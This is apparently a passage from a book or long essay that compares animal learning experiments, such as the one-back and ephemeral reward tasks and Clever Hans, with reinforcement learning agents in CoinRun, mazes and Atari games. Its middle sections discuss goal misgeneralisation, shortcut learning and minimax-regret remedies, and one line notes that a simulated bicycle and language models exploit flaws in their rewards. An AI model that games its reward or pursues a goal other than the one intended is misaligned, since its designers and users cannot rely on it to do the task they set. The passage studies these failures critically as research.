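This seems to have helped the rats, although it looks like an error. Rats like to stay near walls, and these rats avoided the middle hole. A recent reward there partly overcame the avoidance, and the rats that responded more strongly to reward tended to score better. Mustafar and colleagues acknowledge that rats might have done better in a round chamber or with the holes in a vertical line, so their result reflects the apparatus as well as the rats.

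In 1987 the psychologist Euan Macphail argued that species differ on supposed tests of intelligence largely because they differ in perception, motor skills and motivation, as *Macphail (1987) Revisited* recounts. *Are There Differences in “Intelligence” Between Nonhuman Species?* gives an example that supports him. Pigeons carried their training over to new stimuli as well as monkeys did if they had to peck the first stimulus of each trial 20 times and had trained with three stimuli. The monkeys had needed one response and two stimuli.

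### A reward for the previous trial

People don't always do better than other animals at finding out what earns a reward. In the *one-back task*, the outcome of each trial depends on the choice in the previous trial. Nosarzewska, Peng and Zentall (2021), in *Pigeons acquire the 1-back task*, showed pigeons a red or green key, then let them choose between a red and a green one. Choosing the matching colour earned grain, but the grain came only after the pigeon's next choice, whatever that was.

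Six pigeons did 96 trials a session for 30 sessions. Three ended at 71% to 90% correct, while the others pecked mostly on one side and stayed near 50%. The researchers then began repeating trials that a pigeon got wrong. All six showed evidence of learning after this change, and their final accuracy averaged 82.9%. Seven of eight new pigeons that had these repeats from the beginning also learned.

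In *1-Back reinforcement symbolic-matching by humans*, Zentall, Mueller and Peng (2023) gave 103 students 100 trials of a version in which a yellow or blue circle went with a red or green one. Each correct choice earned a point one trial late. Some students received no advice, some were told to use their intuition, and some were told that their choice on the last trial affected the current feedback. About half the students got nine out of ten right in at least one block, and the hint made no reliable difference.

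About 10% of students would reach that standard in one of the ten blocks by guessing, so most of the successes were not due to chance. Yet none of the successful students described the delay when the researchers asked what rule they had used.

A student could succeed without noticing the delay by sticking to one idea for several trials, such as always answering red to yellow and green to blue. If the idea is right, she gets a point on every trial after the first. If not, she gets none and can switch to the opposite pairing. The delay misleads only someone who keeps changing their mind. This explanation is a conjecture, but it fits the way the students learned. They performed at chance in the block before they reached the standard, while pigeons on a similar task improved over about five sessions and levelled off at around 70%.

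Zentall and colleagues caution that the two curves are hard to compare because the training differed. A pigeon gets 2,880 trials in thirty sessions, about 29 times as many as a student had. The Psychonomic Society suggests in a news article that the pigeons may have learned the delay rule that the students missed. The scores don't support this, because the students had chosen correctly without knowing the rule.

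### A choice that pays twice

The *ephemeral reward task* gives an even odder ranking of species. An animal sees two plates of different colours, each with the same small piece of food. If it eats from the "permanent" plate first, the experimenter removes the other plate and the trial ends. If it eats from the "ephemeral" plate first, it may then eat from the other one too. *The Ephemeral Reward Task* (Zentall, Case and colleagues, 2018) reviews the results.

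| Animal | Result on the usual version |
|---|---|
| Cleaner wrasse, a reef fish | Generally learned to take the ephemeral plate first in under 100 trials |
| Grey parrots | Learned fairly easily |
| Capuchin monkeys, orangutans, several chimpanzees | Did not learn within 100 trials |
| Pigeons | Still preferred the permanent option after 400 trials |
| Rats | Had no clear preference after more than 800 trials |

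Few people would conclude that a wrasse is more intelligent than a chimpanzee. Wrasse eat the parasites on larger fish. Some of these fish live on the reef, while others leave if they have to wait, so adult wrasse have a habit that suits the task. Young wrasse do badly at it. The parrots had long experience of other experiments.

How often each colour is followed by food can explain the pigeons' preference. If a pigeon chooses the permanent option first on one trial and the ephemeral option first on another, it gets food twice from the permanent option and once from the ephemeral one. A bird that credits each reward to the colour it has just pecked will come to prefer the permanent colour. Zentall's group tested this by turning the remaining colour white after an ephemeral choice, so that the two original colours were followed by food equally often. The pigeons then chose the two options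 about equally often.

To get pigeons to prefer the ephemeral option, which was the better one, the researchers made them wait 20 seconds between choosing and receiving the first food. By the end of 400 trials, these pigeons chose it 90% of the time. Other pigeons waited 20 seconds before choosing, so that their trials were just as long, and never came to prefer it. Rats also learned when the delay came after their choice. Monkeys learned when they chose with a joystick or when coloured cups hid the food.

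Zentall and colleagues suggest that the delay made the animals less impulsive. They also offer a simpler explanation based on timing. Without the delay, the first food comes at once and the second about 2.5 seconds later. With the delay, they come after about 20 and 22.5 seconds. The difference is proportionally much smaller, so the animal may connect both foods with its choice.

If timing was the trouble, the pigeons had not discovered that one choice brought two rewards, whereas impulsive pigeons might have known this but been unable to resist the nearest food. To test which explanation is right, one could train pigeons for 400 trials without the delay and then introduce it. Pigeons that already knew about the two rewards should improve within a few trials, as the mice did when the lick tube disappeared.

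### Withholding the instructions or changing the task

Not telling people the task makes their problem more like the animals'. It can also show that a human result doesn't depend on such instruction. In one test of reasoning, subjects learn to choose A over B, B over C, C over D and D over E, then choose between B and D for the first time. *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals* reports that people told only to learn by trial and error reliably chose B, as other animals do.

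The main drawback of giving people no instructions is that some never discover the task. One of the five students who looked for the striped patch never did, and neither did about half of those given the one-back task. If researchers exclude these people, they compare animals with people selected for being good at discovery. If they include them, the average human score reflects both whether people discovered the task and how well they could do it. Even without instructions, people also know that they are in an experiment and that a tone or a point probably means success.

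The alternative is to match what the task demands of each species and let the procedures differ. *The Spatial Similarity Task* (Borzello, Supian and Chiba, 2026) does this by adapting a rat memory test for people. A person uses a controller to walk through a virtual arena to a marked place, returns to the start, waits seven seconds, and then has to pick that place over another one. The closer together the two places are, the harder they should be to tell apart in memory.

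A direct copy of the rats' maze was too easy for people, who got nearly everything right. The researchers made the walls transparent, then removed them, and increased the number of places from 14 to 27. They also removed landmarks such as a windmill because people were using them to put the route into words. In the final version, people still scored above 90% at most distances but did worse when the places were next to each other. Researchers can then compare how accuracy changes with distance in each species, which is more informative than comparing overall scores.

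The drawback is that someone has to decide what the task demands. Each change that made the test harder for people also made it less like the rats' test, so a sceptic can argue that it now measures something else. Borzello and colleagues designed the task to engage the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, but have not yet shown that it does. They also don't claim that the rat and human versions are equivalent.

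Borzello and colleagues checked whether instructions mattered by giving them to 15 people and training another 20 without words. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.264), and they conclude that the two kinds of training give comparable results. But the 95% confidence interval runs from −4.5 to 15.7 percentage points, so a difference of 15 points is still compatible with the data. Halving the width of that interval would take about four times as many people. The wordless training also included demonstrations, which are a form of instruction. Borzello and colleagues consider it impractical to train people the way animals are trained, so for now their comparison can't show how people would do if they had to discover this task from reward alone.

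## When the reward fits two tasks: Clever Hans and CoinRun

A high score can mislead an experimenter as badly as a low one, because a subject can earn rewards without doing the intended task. The rats in the three-lights experiment probably did this by responding to brightness instead of flicker.

The best-known case is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to read, do arithmetic, name musical notes and work out the day of the week for a given date. Hans answered by tapping a front hoof. His owner, a former mathematics teacher named von Osten, had taught him for years, rewarding correct answers with bits of bread or carrot. In 1904 newspapers argued about how Hans did it. Sceptics suspected signals from von Osten's hat, his coat or the hand he put in his carrot pocket, but a professional trainer who looked hard for signals found none. *Clever Hans*, by the psychologist Oskar Pfungst, describes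 the experiments that settled the question.

### Questions the questioner couldn't answer

Pfungst began with a test that would work whatever the signal was. He had people ask Hans questions without knowing the answers. If Hans could read a number on a card, he could still answer when the questioner hadn't seen it. Pfungst alternated these questions with ones the questioner knew the answers to, so that tiredness or distraction couldn't explain the failures.

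| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when the questioner did not |
|---|---|---|
| Tap the number on a card | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Find a given word on a row of placards | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Add two numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Count the balls on a counting frame | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

To test addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans heard both. Information could still leak. Hans got 4 of 14 calendar questions right when the questioner didn't know the answers, but his keeper was standing by and knew which days of the week those four dates fell on.

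To find out how Hans was getting the answers, Pfungst fitted him with large blinders. Hans got 2 of 35 questions right when he couldn't see the questioner, and 50 of 56 when he could. He wore the blinders in both cases, so discomfort doesn't explain the failures. In another 11 tests, nobody could be sure whether he had seen the questioner.

Those uncertain cases had caused trouble with an earlier, smaller pair of blinders. Hans was right 24% of the time when he clearly couldn't see the questioner, and 72% of the time in the 39 tests where it was uncertain whether he could. Von Osten counted the uncertain tests as ones in which Hans couldn't see the questioner. This raised Hans's score for those tests to about 53%, which would suggest that he didn't need a visual signal.

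### The movement that stopped the hoof

Pfungst found the signal by watching von Osten closely. After asking a question, the questioner leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When Hans reached the right number, the questioner's head jerked up a little, and Hans stopped. The questioners didn't know they were doing this. People who watched Pfungst work with the horse never noticed his movements unless they knew what to look for.

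Observers with stopwatches timed the jerk and the horse's response. The jerk usually came first when Pfungst or another regular questioner, Schillings, asked the questions, but the results for von Osten were mixed because his movements were so small. Making the movements on purpose gave better evidence. In 29 of 30 tests, lowering the head a little started Hans tapping. When Pfungst asked for 13 but stayed bent until he had counted 20, Hans tapped 20. Another time, Pfungst asked for the sum of 3 and 4 but stayed bent until 14, and Hans tapped 14.

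Pfungst also explains how an honest teacher could have trained this response. In the early lessons, the wooden pins, balls and spoken numbers changed from one question to the next, but von Osten always straightened up at the last tap. Hans got a carrot only if he stopped then. As Hans improved, von Osten grew less tense and moved less, so the horse had to respond to smaller and smaller movements. If this is right, von Osten skilfully shaped Hans's behaviour for a task he didn't know he was setting. Pfungst had not seen those lessons, so his account is a reconstruction.

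Pfungst concluded that Hans could neither read nor count, but his tests show only that Hans wasn't doing either. Counting would have earned Hans no more carrots than watching the questioner, so he had little reason to learn to count even if he was able to learn. To find out whether a horse can learn to count, someone would have to train it from the start with questioners who never know the answer.

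### A coin at the end of every level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues produced a similar error in a computer program. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the program's actions, and training adjusts the network to raise the reward. In *goal misgeneralisation*, a program keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue an unintended goal that the training rewards had not ruled out. Langosco and colleagues describe their experiments as the first to demonstrate it.

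Their main example uses CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to avoid monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. Touching the coin earns 10 points, the only reward in the game, and ends the level. The researchers trained the program on 100,000 different levels, all with the coin at the far right. They then moved the coin to a random place that the character could reach. The program still avoided the obstacles competently, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

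In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested their program on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a crude program that only moved or jumped to the right at random. Many of the coins lay in the way of a program moving right. The trained program's small advantage could come from being better at surviving. In one level it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

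Langosco and colleagues scored their test differently, by comparing their program with one that couldn't detect the coin. Their program missed the coin somewhat less often, so the coin probably had some effect on its behavior.

In CoinRun, the program earned points if and only if it got the coin, so the reward itself was not at fault. The simulated bicycle that rode in circles, by contrast, collected points by exploiting a flaw in its reward, as language models sometimes do.

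### Why the reward couldn't settle it

Two designers might train programs on levels where the coin is always at the end. One wants a program that collects coins and the other wants one that reaches the end of the level, and each gives 10 points for success. Both rewards come at the same moments for the same actions, so if the designers start with identical networks and the same random numbers, they will finish with identical programs. Once the coin moves, that program can't do what both designers want.

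More training levels of the same kind wouldn't help. The goal the program learns depends on its *biases*, meaning whatever makes some rules easier to learn than others for that network and training method. To find out which goal it has learned, someone has to test it in a situation where the two goals lead to different behaviour, and moving the coin does not always create one.

| Level | Program that seeks the coin | Program that runs to the end |
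|---|---|---|
| Coin at the far right | Gets the coin, 10 points | Gets the coin, 10 points |
| Coin halfway, on the only path | Gets the coin, 10 points | Runs into the coin, 10 points |
| Coin halfway, on a ledge above the path | Climbs to the coin, 10 points | Passes underneath, 0 points |

Suppose an observer first thinks the two goals equally likely. After any number of successes on levels like those in the top two rows, the odds are still 1 to 1, because both programs would have succeeded. Now suppose that on the ledge level a coin-seeker misses the coin 5% of the time, by accident, and an end-runner misses it 95% of the time. One miss moves the odds to 19 to 1 in favour of the end-runner, and a second miss on another such level moves them to 361 to 1. Von Osten had years of successes like those in the top row. Pfungst created the equivalent of the ledge level by having people ask a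 hundred or so questions without knowing the answers.

A program in *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) resembles Clever Hans even more closely. It earned points for visiting coloured spheres in an order that it had to find out each time. During training, another character visited the spheres in the correct order, and the program learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced this character with one that took a wrong order. The program kept following and losing points, even though its input included its recent rewards. When the researchers instead turned its view upside down, it got stuck near one spot. Shah and colleagues count only the first failure as goal misgeneralisation, because in the second the program had also lost its skill.

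The problem also arises without reward. If every photograph of a cow in a training set shows grass, a program that learns from labelled pictures may learn to recognise grass and fail to recognise a cow on a beach. Researchers call this *shortcut learning*. The CoinRun program visibly kept its ability to cross a level, but this program only gives a label, so it is harder to tell whether it lacks an ability or has learned the wrong task.

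### Monkeys that learned the answers

Animals can earn high scores this way without any unintended signal from the experimenter. *The ‘Shoulds’ and ‘Coulds’ of Meaningful Failures* (Washburn and Whitham, 2018) describes an attempt to teach four rhesus monkeys to copy lines with a joystick. A monkey saw a horizontal or vertical line at the top of a screen and a square of four dots below it. The cursor started on one of the dots and left a trail as it moved. The monkey got a food pellet if it moved the cursor to the dot that completed a copy of the line.

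With two lines and four starting dots, there were only eight problems. A monkey could solve them all by learning to copy the line, or by memorising which dot earned a pellet in each. All four monkeys reached at least 80% correct, compared with 33% expected from guessing. Then the researchers mixed in diagonal lines, for which the memorised answers were useless. The monkeys got 6 of 32 new problems right, fewer than the 11 or so expected from guessing, and tended to choose dots that had earned pellets before.

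With more training the monkeys passed 80% on diagonals too, so the movement itself was not too difficult for them. But when the researchers introduced figures made of two lines, the monkeys again failed to apply what they had learned. They seem to have learned each answer separately. Washburn and Whitham call this *associative drift*, by analogy with the Brelands' instinctive drift, because the animal settles into particular rewarded associations although a general rule would serve it better. They don't conclude that monkeys can't learn to draw, since training with so few problems, repeated so many times, may have encouraged memorising.

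In their other example, five monkeys trained for 11 months on a game of repeating sequences of coloured lights and tones. They never scored above 25%, which they could get by always choosing one colour or one side. When the researchers reduced the reward for a favourite choice, the monkeys switched to another favourite. Three of five monkeys in an earlier study had learned the game, so the species can do it. The rewards did distinguish the intended rule from the monkeys' habits, but the monkeys never found the rule. In the drawing task, by contrast, both ways of responding earned full reward until the diagonals appeared.

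### Which goal does a program learn?

Langosco and colleagues suggest that a program is more likely to learn an unintended goal if that goal is simpler than the intended one or comes up more often. One of their programs earned points only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so finding keys was most of the work. When the researchers instead gave it twice as many keys as chests, the program went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although it needed only half of them.

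Another program learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it relied more on colour than on shape.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite in other mazes. Their programs learned to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, and later tended to go to objects of the same shape rather than the same colour. A designer therefore can't assume that a program will go by colour or by shape, and has to test it.

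Brown and Young tested 108 programs. Twelve had trained on a single object and the other 96 on two objects, one after the other. Each program then faced 276 pairs of objects, with 100 mazes for each pair. The researchers gave every object a score s for each program, so that the probability of its choosing A over B was

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp[−(s_A − s_B)]).

If A scores one point more than B, and B one point more than C, the program should choose A over B and B over C 73% of the time each, and A over C 88% of the time. Training did not require the choices to fit this pattern, but scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

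Two programs trained on the same two objects in a different order can also have quite different preferences, because programs still valued features of the earlier object even when these had no part in the later task. If both objects were red, for example, the program came to value red more, and it valued the later object's shape less than if the colours had differed. An animal's early shaping steps might have similar lasting effects, which is another reason to report them.

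Brown and Young use these regularities to predict, from a program's training history alone, what it will prefer. Their model, partly inspired by models of animal learning, represents the program by a few numbers and simulates how each stage of training should change them. They report accurate predictions, including for types of training sequence they had not used to fit the model. The mazes are deliberately simple, and it isn't yet known whether a few numbers would be enough for a program with more complicated training.

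### Is "goal" the right word?

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) states as fact that the CoinRun program learns the goal of going to the end of the level. This may be an overstatement, because the crude program that Armstrong and colleagues used for comparison also heads for the end of the level, and it only presses buttons at random from a short list. A program can run to the right without representing the end of the level or wanting to get there.

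Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that more than one goal could explain what they saw. For instance, the program might have been heading for the tall wall at the end of each level. They tested this with a wall that the character could walk through. All 114 times the character reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. This rules out the wall as its destination, but it also makes "reach the end of the level" a poor description of its goal. A program that just keeps going right has no destination, and its behavior is hard to distinguish from a habit.

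The program had a second part, the *critic*, which estimated how much reward was still to come and guided the training of the part that acted. The critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no clear difference to these values. If the two parts can be said to have goals, their goals differed.

Shah and colleagues avoid some of these difficulties by defining a goal through behaviour. They count a program's behaviour as consistent with a goal in some setting if it performs the matching task well there, whether or not it represents the goal internally. Goal misgeneralisation also requires the program to be capable of the intended task, which they take to mean that it could do the task well after a little extra training. Defining goals this way requires no claim about desires, but it allows several goals to fit the same behaviour.

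Langosco and colleagues propose a stricter test. They ask whether a path is more probable for a system that pursues one of a list of goals or for a system that responds in fixed ways to what is in front of it. In a small grid, they calculated a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's old location was goal-directed, and 0.067 for a path that mostly wandered. But they had constructed these paths themselves, and they say the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so they can't easily use it to settle the CoinRun case.

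Any such test depends on which candidates it includes. In *States as goal-directed concepts*, Amir, Niv and Langdon (2023) inferred the goals of rats choosing between two drinking wells by fitting weights for how much the rats preferred larger drinks, shorter waits and one side over the other. The rats gave more weight to large and quick drinks than simulated rats choosing at random did. The analysis could not have detected a different goal, such as saving effort.

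"Goal" is still a useful word for behaviour that keeps leading to the same outcome when the obstacles and the starting point change. By that standard, Brown and Young have better evidence of a goal than CoinRun provides, because their programs reached preferred objects in new places and ranked those objects consistently. For CoinRun, "tends to run right" is a safer description because it claims less. The practical warning is the same either way, because the designer wanted the coin and the program often left it behind.

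### Making the goals come apart during training

The simplest remedy is to include some training situations where the goals diverge. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the program ran past it much less often, and doing so in more levels helped further. If the levels used by Armstrong and colleagues are a guide, a program that only ran right would miss fewer than half of these random coins. It would therefore have lost less than 1% of its possible reward in training by ignoring the coin, but that loss was evidently enough to change what the program learned.

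Small changes don't always work so well. In one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, the cheese had always been in the top right-hand corner, but then it began to appear anywhere in a small region around that corner. The program kept heading for the corner until the region was quite large.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why including a few such situations in training may not be enough. Suppose a program can earn between 0 and 1 in each maze, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of the training mazes. A program that always runs to the corner averages at least 0.99. Training is never perfect, and if it only gets within 0.01 of the best possible average, it may produce this program. If the cheese is away from the corner in 90% of new mazes, the same program could average as little as 0.10.

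Their alternative is to train against the worst case. The *regret* of a policy π in a maze θ is the reward it misses there,

G(π, θ) = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ),

where V is the expected reward and the maximum is over all policies π′. A second process, the adversary, looks for the mazes in which the program's regret is greatest, and the program trains on those. The corner-runner has no regret when the cheese is in the corner and a regret of up to 1 when it isn't, so the adversary keeps moving the cheese until the program goes after it.

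The guarantee holds because a policy that can see the whole maze could in principle act optimally in every maze, so the smallest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A program trained to within 0.01 of that minimum therefore has a regret of at most 0.01 in any maze, and so an average regret of at most 0.01 over any mixture of mazes.

A great advantage of this method is that the designer doesn't have to guess the unintended goal in advance. Similarly, people could test Hans with questions the questioner couldn't answer without first suspecting the questioner's head movements. But the method requires training situations in which the intended and unintended goals call for different behaviour, and the reward must be correct in those situations. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' experiments, agents trained with existing methods of this kind misgeneralised less than agents trained on randomly chosen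 mazes. They still misgeneralised sometimes, because a real adversary doesn't always find the worst maze.

Armstrong and colleagues tried to correct the CoinRun program without giving it any reward on the new levels. Their proprietary method compared pictures from 50 new levels with the training levels and produced two candidate rewards, one for getting the coin and one for being at the right-hand end. A person then looked at a picture illustrating each and chose the coin. This one bit of instruction settled which task was intended, which 100,000 training levels had not done. The program had originally trained for 200 million steps. After another 100,000 steps with the chosen reward, it got the coin in 71.70% of levels, up from 59.13%.

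A little extra training did help, as Shah and colleagues' definition of capability requires, but the program still missed more than a quarter of the coins. Armstrong and colleagues don't report how well a program does if it trains with the true reward on randomly placed coins from the start. Without that comparison, we can't tell how many of the remaining misses happened because the program hadn't fully learned what the task was, and how many because the levels were too hard for it.

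## People and learning programs at Atari games

The CoinRun program got 10 points for each coin and no other information about what its designers wanted. An earlier program had the same problem in dozens of games, and its results started a long argument about why people learn new games so much faster.

### How the deep Q-network learned

Mnih and colleagues (2015), in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, trained a program called the deep Q-network, or DQN, from scratch on each of 49 Atari 2600 games. The program received the pixels on the screen and changes in the score, and it chose joystick moves. It had no input for words, so nobody could tell it which figure it controlled or what the game was about.

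These programs usually get simplified versions of the screen and the score. *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (2026) describes the common practice, in which the program receives the last four frames in grey, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, and only the sign of each change in the score. It therefore can't distinguish a gain of 10 points from a gain of 1,000, which makes its task a little different from a human player's.

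The method, Q-learning, estimates a value Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s. This is the total reward the program can expect, with later rewards counting for less, if it takes that action and plays as well as it can afterwards. After each move it adjusts the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state, γ is the discount factor and α sets how far the estimate moves. The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. Suppose a jump has an estimated value of 2, earns 1 point and leads to a state whose best action has a value of 3. With γ = 0.99, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 3 = 3.97, and with α = 0.1 the estimate rises from 2 to 2.197. The move before the jump earned nothing, but its target now includes this higher value, so its estimate rises the next time the program makes that move, and credit for the point spreads back one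 move at a time.

If every estimate starts at zero and the program never scores, every target is also zero and the estimates don't change. Like the simulated bicycle that kept falling over, the program has to reach a reward by accident before it can start to find out what the task is.

An Atari game has far too many states for a table of values, so DQN used a neural network to estimate them:

1. The network takes in the recent frames and produces one estimate for each action.
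2. The program usually takes the action with the highest estimate, and sometimes a random one.
3. It stores the frames, the action, the reward and the frames that followed.
4. Once every four steps, it draws a random batch of stored experiences and changes the network's weights to bring its estimates closer to their targets. An older copy of the network supplies the targets, so that they don't shift with every update.

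According to Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, performance deteriorated severely without the stored experiences.

Mnih and colleagues compared DQN with a professional games tester and counted it as reaching human level in 29 of the 49 games. The tester had practised each game for about two hours, while DQN had trained on 200 million frames of each, or about 924 hours of play.

### Frostbite

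DQN did especially badly at Frostbite. The player hops between drifting ice floes. Landing on a white floe turns it blue and adds a piece to an igloo. Once the igloo is complete, the player has to get inside before time runs out. Fish are worth extra points, while bears and cold water are fatal.

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) used this game as a test case. After its 924 hours, DQN scored less than 10% of the tester's score. Later versions reached 83% and 96%, but they also learned slowly. One was below 3.5% after two hours, compared with about 1.5% for random play, and still at 19% after 116 hours.

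Two of the paper's authors watched two minutes of expert play, practised the game for no more than 20 minutes and scored 7,810 and 6,710 in their last sessions, compared with the tester's average of 4,335. These are single sessions by two people who had thought hard about the game, but the difference in learning speed is still clear.

The game's scoring even helped DQN. Every landing on a white floe earns points, so the score rewards the steps towards an igloo, much as a trainer does when shaping a pigeon. Lake and colleagues note that without these points the program would have had to build a whole igloo by accident. A person can guess from the screen that the goal is to finish the igloo.

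They also point out that a person who can play Frostbite can take on a new goal given in words, such as getting the lowest possible score, catching as many fish as possible, or beating a friend by only a little so as not to embarrass them. DQN would need retraining for each of these goals. It is model-free, like the simpler learner in the two-step task, so it stores how many points each action is worth but not where the action leads. It can't even get the lowest score by picking the action with the lowest value, because every value assumes that the program will play for points from then on.

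One reviewer objected that people and DQN aren't solving the same task, because people have spent years solving related problems before they play Frostbite, while DQN starts from scratch. Lake and colleagues agreed and said this was another way of putting their own point.

### Where data efficiency stands now

Researchers now often limit a program to about two hours of play (100,000 steps of four frames each) instead of 924, on a set of 26 games called Atari 100K. They use it to measure *sample efficiency*, or how well a learner performs after a given amount of experience. Scores are scaled so that random play gets 0 and the human player gets 1.

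BBF, the program in *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer and colleagues, 2023), beat the human score in 12 of the 26 games. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026) trained five such networks together and averaged their value estimates. This program scored 0.96 over the middle half of all results, compared with 0.84 for a single network and 0.72 for a single network about five times as large. On this measure, programs now do about as well after two hours as the tester did.

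A score near 1 can combine very different results across games, though. BBF's published scores work out to 12.8 in Breakout, where the player keeps a ball in play, and 0.14 in Alien. The set of 26 games also leaves out games that require advanced exploration or memory, where it is hardest to find out what earns points. "Human" still usually means the tester of 2015, whose scores *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) uses as its reference.

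The programs made this progress while still learning from pixels and points, without being told anything about the games. So, at least in these 26 games, much of DQN's slowness came from how it learned rather than from its lack of instructions.

### Reading the manual before the first game

Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues measured how fast ordinary people learn Atari games in *Human Learning in Atari* (2017). They recruited people online who had never played the game they were given, told them which keys to use and asked them to work out the rest. In all four games, people did better than random play within a minute. In three of them, they reached the professional tester's level within 15 minutes. In Frostbite and Venture, they also passed a later version of DQN that had trained for 920 hours.

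The comparison somewhat favors the people, because each person's curve shows their best score so far, while the tester's level is an average over many games.

The researchers also varied what people knew before they started playing Frostbite. In one version they blurred the animals, so players could see that something was there but not whether it was a bird or a fish.

| Before the first game | People | Average first score | 95% confidence interval |
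|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71 | 356 | 167 to 545 |
| No help, blurred animals | 63 | 417 | 216 to 618 |
| Watched someone else play for 86 seconds | 72 | 1,144 | 683 to 1,605 |
| Read the game's original manual | 72 | 1,848 | 1,144 to 2,552 |

Reading the manual multiplied the first score by five. The manual described the objects and the goal but gave no practice with the keys, so nearly all of this gain must come from finding out what the task was. The readers hadn't seen anyone play, so the gain also shows that people can benefit without copying a good player. Their first scores were only about 43% of the tester's practised average, and practice presumably accounts for much of the remaining gap.

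Tsividis and colleagues estimate that the manual and the video each helped players about as much as five minutes of normal play. That is a modest benefit, even before subtracting the time spent reading. Frostbite is fairly easy for a person to work out.

They conclude from the blurred version that knowing what the objects are matters little in Frostbite. The birds in the game push the player around, which players wouldn't expect of a bird, so recognising one may not help much. But the averages and intervals imply that the true effect of blurring could be anywhere from a loss of about 215 points (60% of the normal score) to a gain of about 335. The water, the floes and the igloo also stayed recognisable, and they may be the objects that reveal the goal.

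### A game with the pictures changed

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, tested knowledge of objects much more thoroughly. They built a game in which a figure climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a pink monster, picks up a key and takes it to a door. They then changed the pictures but kept the same rules and shortest route. A separate group of 120 people played each version. The researchers told players to finish as quickly as possible using the arrow keys, but not what they had to do to finish.

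| Version | Average time to finish (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Objects and ladders appear as plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins and ice cream for dangers and fire for ladders | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Plain blocks, plus decoy blocks all along the platforms | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
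| The same, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| All of these visual clues hidden at once | 20 | 40 |

Three other versions changed how the game worked for the player. Ladders that needed alternating left and right presses raised the time to 3.6 minutes. Turning the whole game on its side and reversing the arrow keys each raised it to about 3 minutes.

In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door, but only 42 of 120 people did when plain blocks replaced the pictures. A picture of a key therefore suggests what the player is supposed to do, as well as identifying the object.

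Decoy blocks slowed people more than plain blocks did. A player can't tell what a plain block is but can still see that it might be worth a visit, whereas decoys everywhere leave no obvious place to try next. In the hardest version, people wandered almost at random, and so many gave up that Dubey and colleagues had to raise the pay. If the people who stayed were the better players, that version was harder than the 20-minute figure suggests.

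The full game was too difficult for the learning programs of the time, so the researchers used a smaller game. Its only reward came at the end, and a standard program didn't come close to finishing after 10 million steps, so they used one that also generated its own reward for reaching situations it couldn't predict. In a first comparison, people needed about 3,000 key presses with the normal pictures and 6,500 with unfamiliar ones, while this program needed about 4 million with either.

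In further versions of the smaller game, hiding what the objects were, where they were or what could be stood on made no reliable difference to the program. Making every platform look different nearly doubled the number of steps it needed. Dubey and colleagues attribute this to the design of its network, which applies the same pattern detectors all over the screen, so that even the program started with an assumption that things that look alike behave alike. The averages cover only five successful runs of each version, so they could miss small effects and don't show how often the program failed.

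Knowing about games can also make people do worse. In another small game with a robot and a princess, 30 people went straight to the princess, which ended the game. They missed rewards hidden in the empty space, and a program moving at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

### Giving the manual to a program

A manual that helps people play a game might also help a program learn it. *Read and Reap the Rewards* (Wu, Fan and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to use a manual to train a program that can't read. One language model picks out the passages about the goal and each important object. A second answers questions about each object, such as whether you should hit a ghost if you want to win. Whenever the player's figure touches the object, the learning program gets 5 extra points if the answer was yes and loses 5 if it was no.

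Most Atari games award points often. The researchers made three of them harder by holding back the score until the end of the game, then trained programs using three standard learning methods, A2C, PPO and R2D1. Each entry gives the average score over three runs with the manual, followed by the score with the game's reward alone.

| Game | A2C | PPO | R2D1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis | −5.2 / −23 | −8.1 / −23 | −2.2 / −23 |
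| Ms. Pac-Man | 455 / 387 | 284 / 200 | 3,001 / 1,999 |
| Breakout | −4.5 / 2.1 | 10.2 / 1.9 | 10 / 2.1 |

The A2C result for Breakout is probably a misprint, since the game has no negative scores and another table in the paper gives 14.

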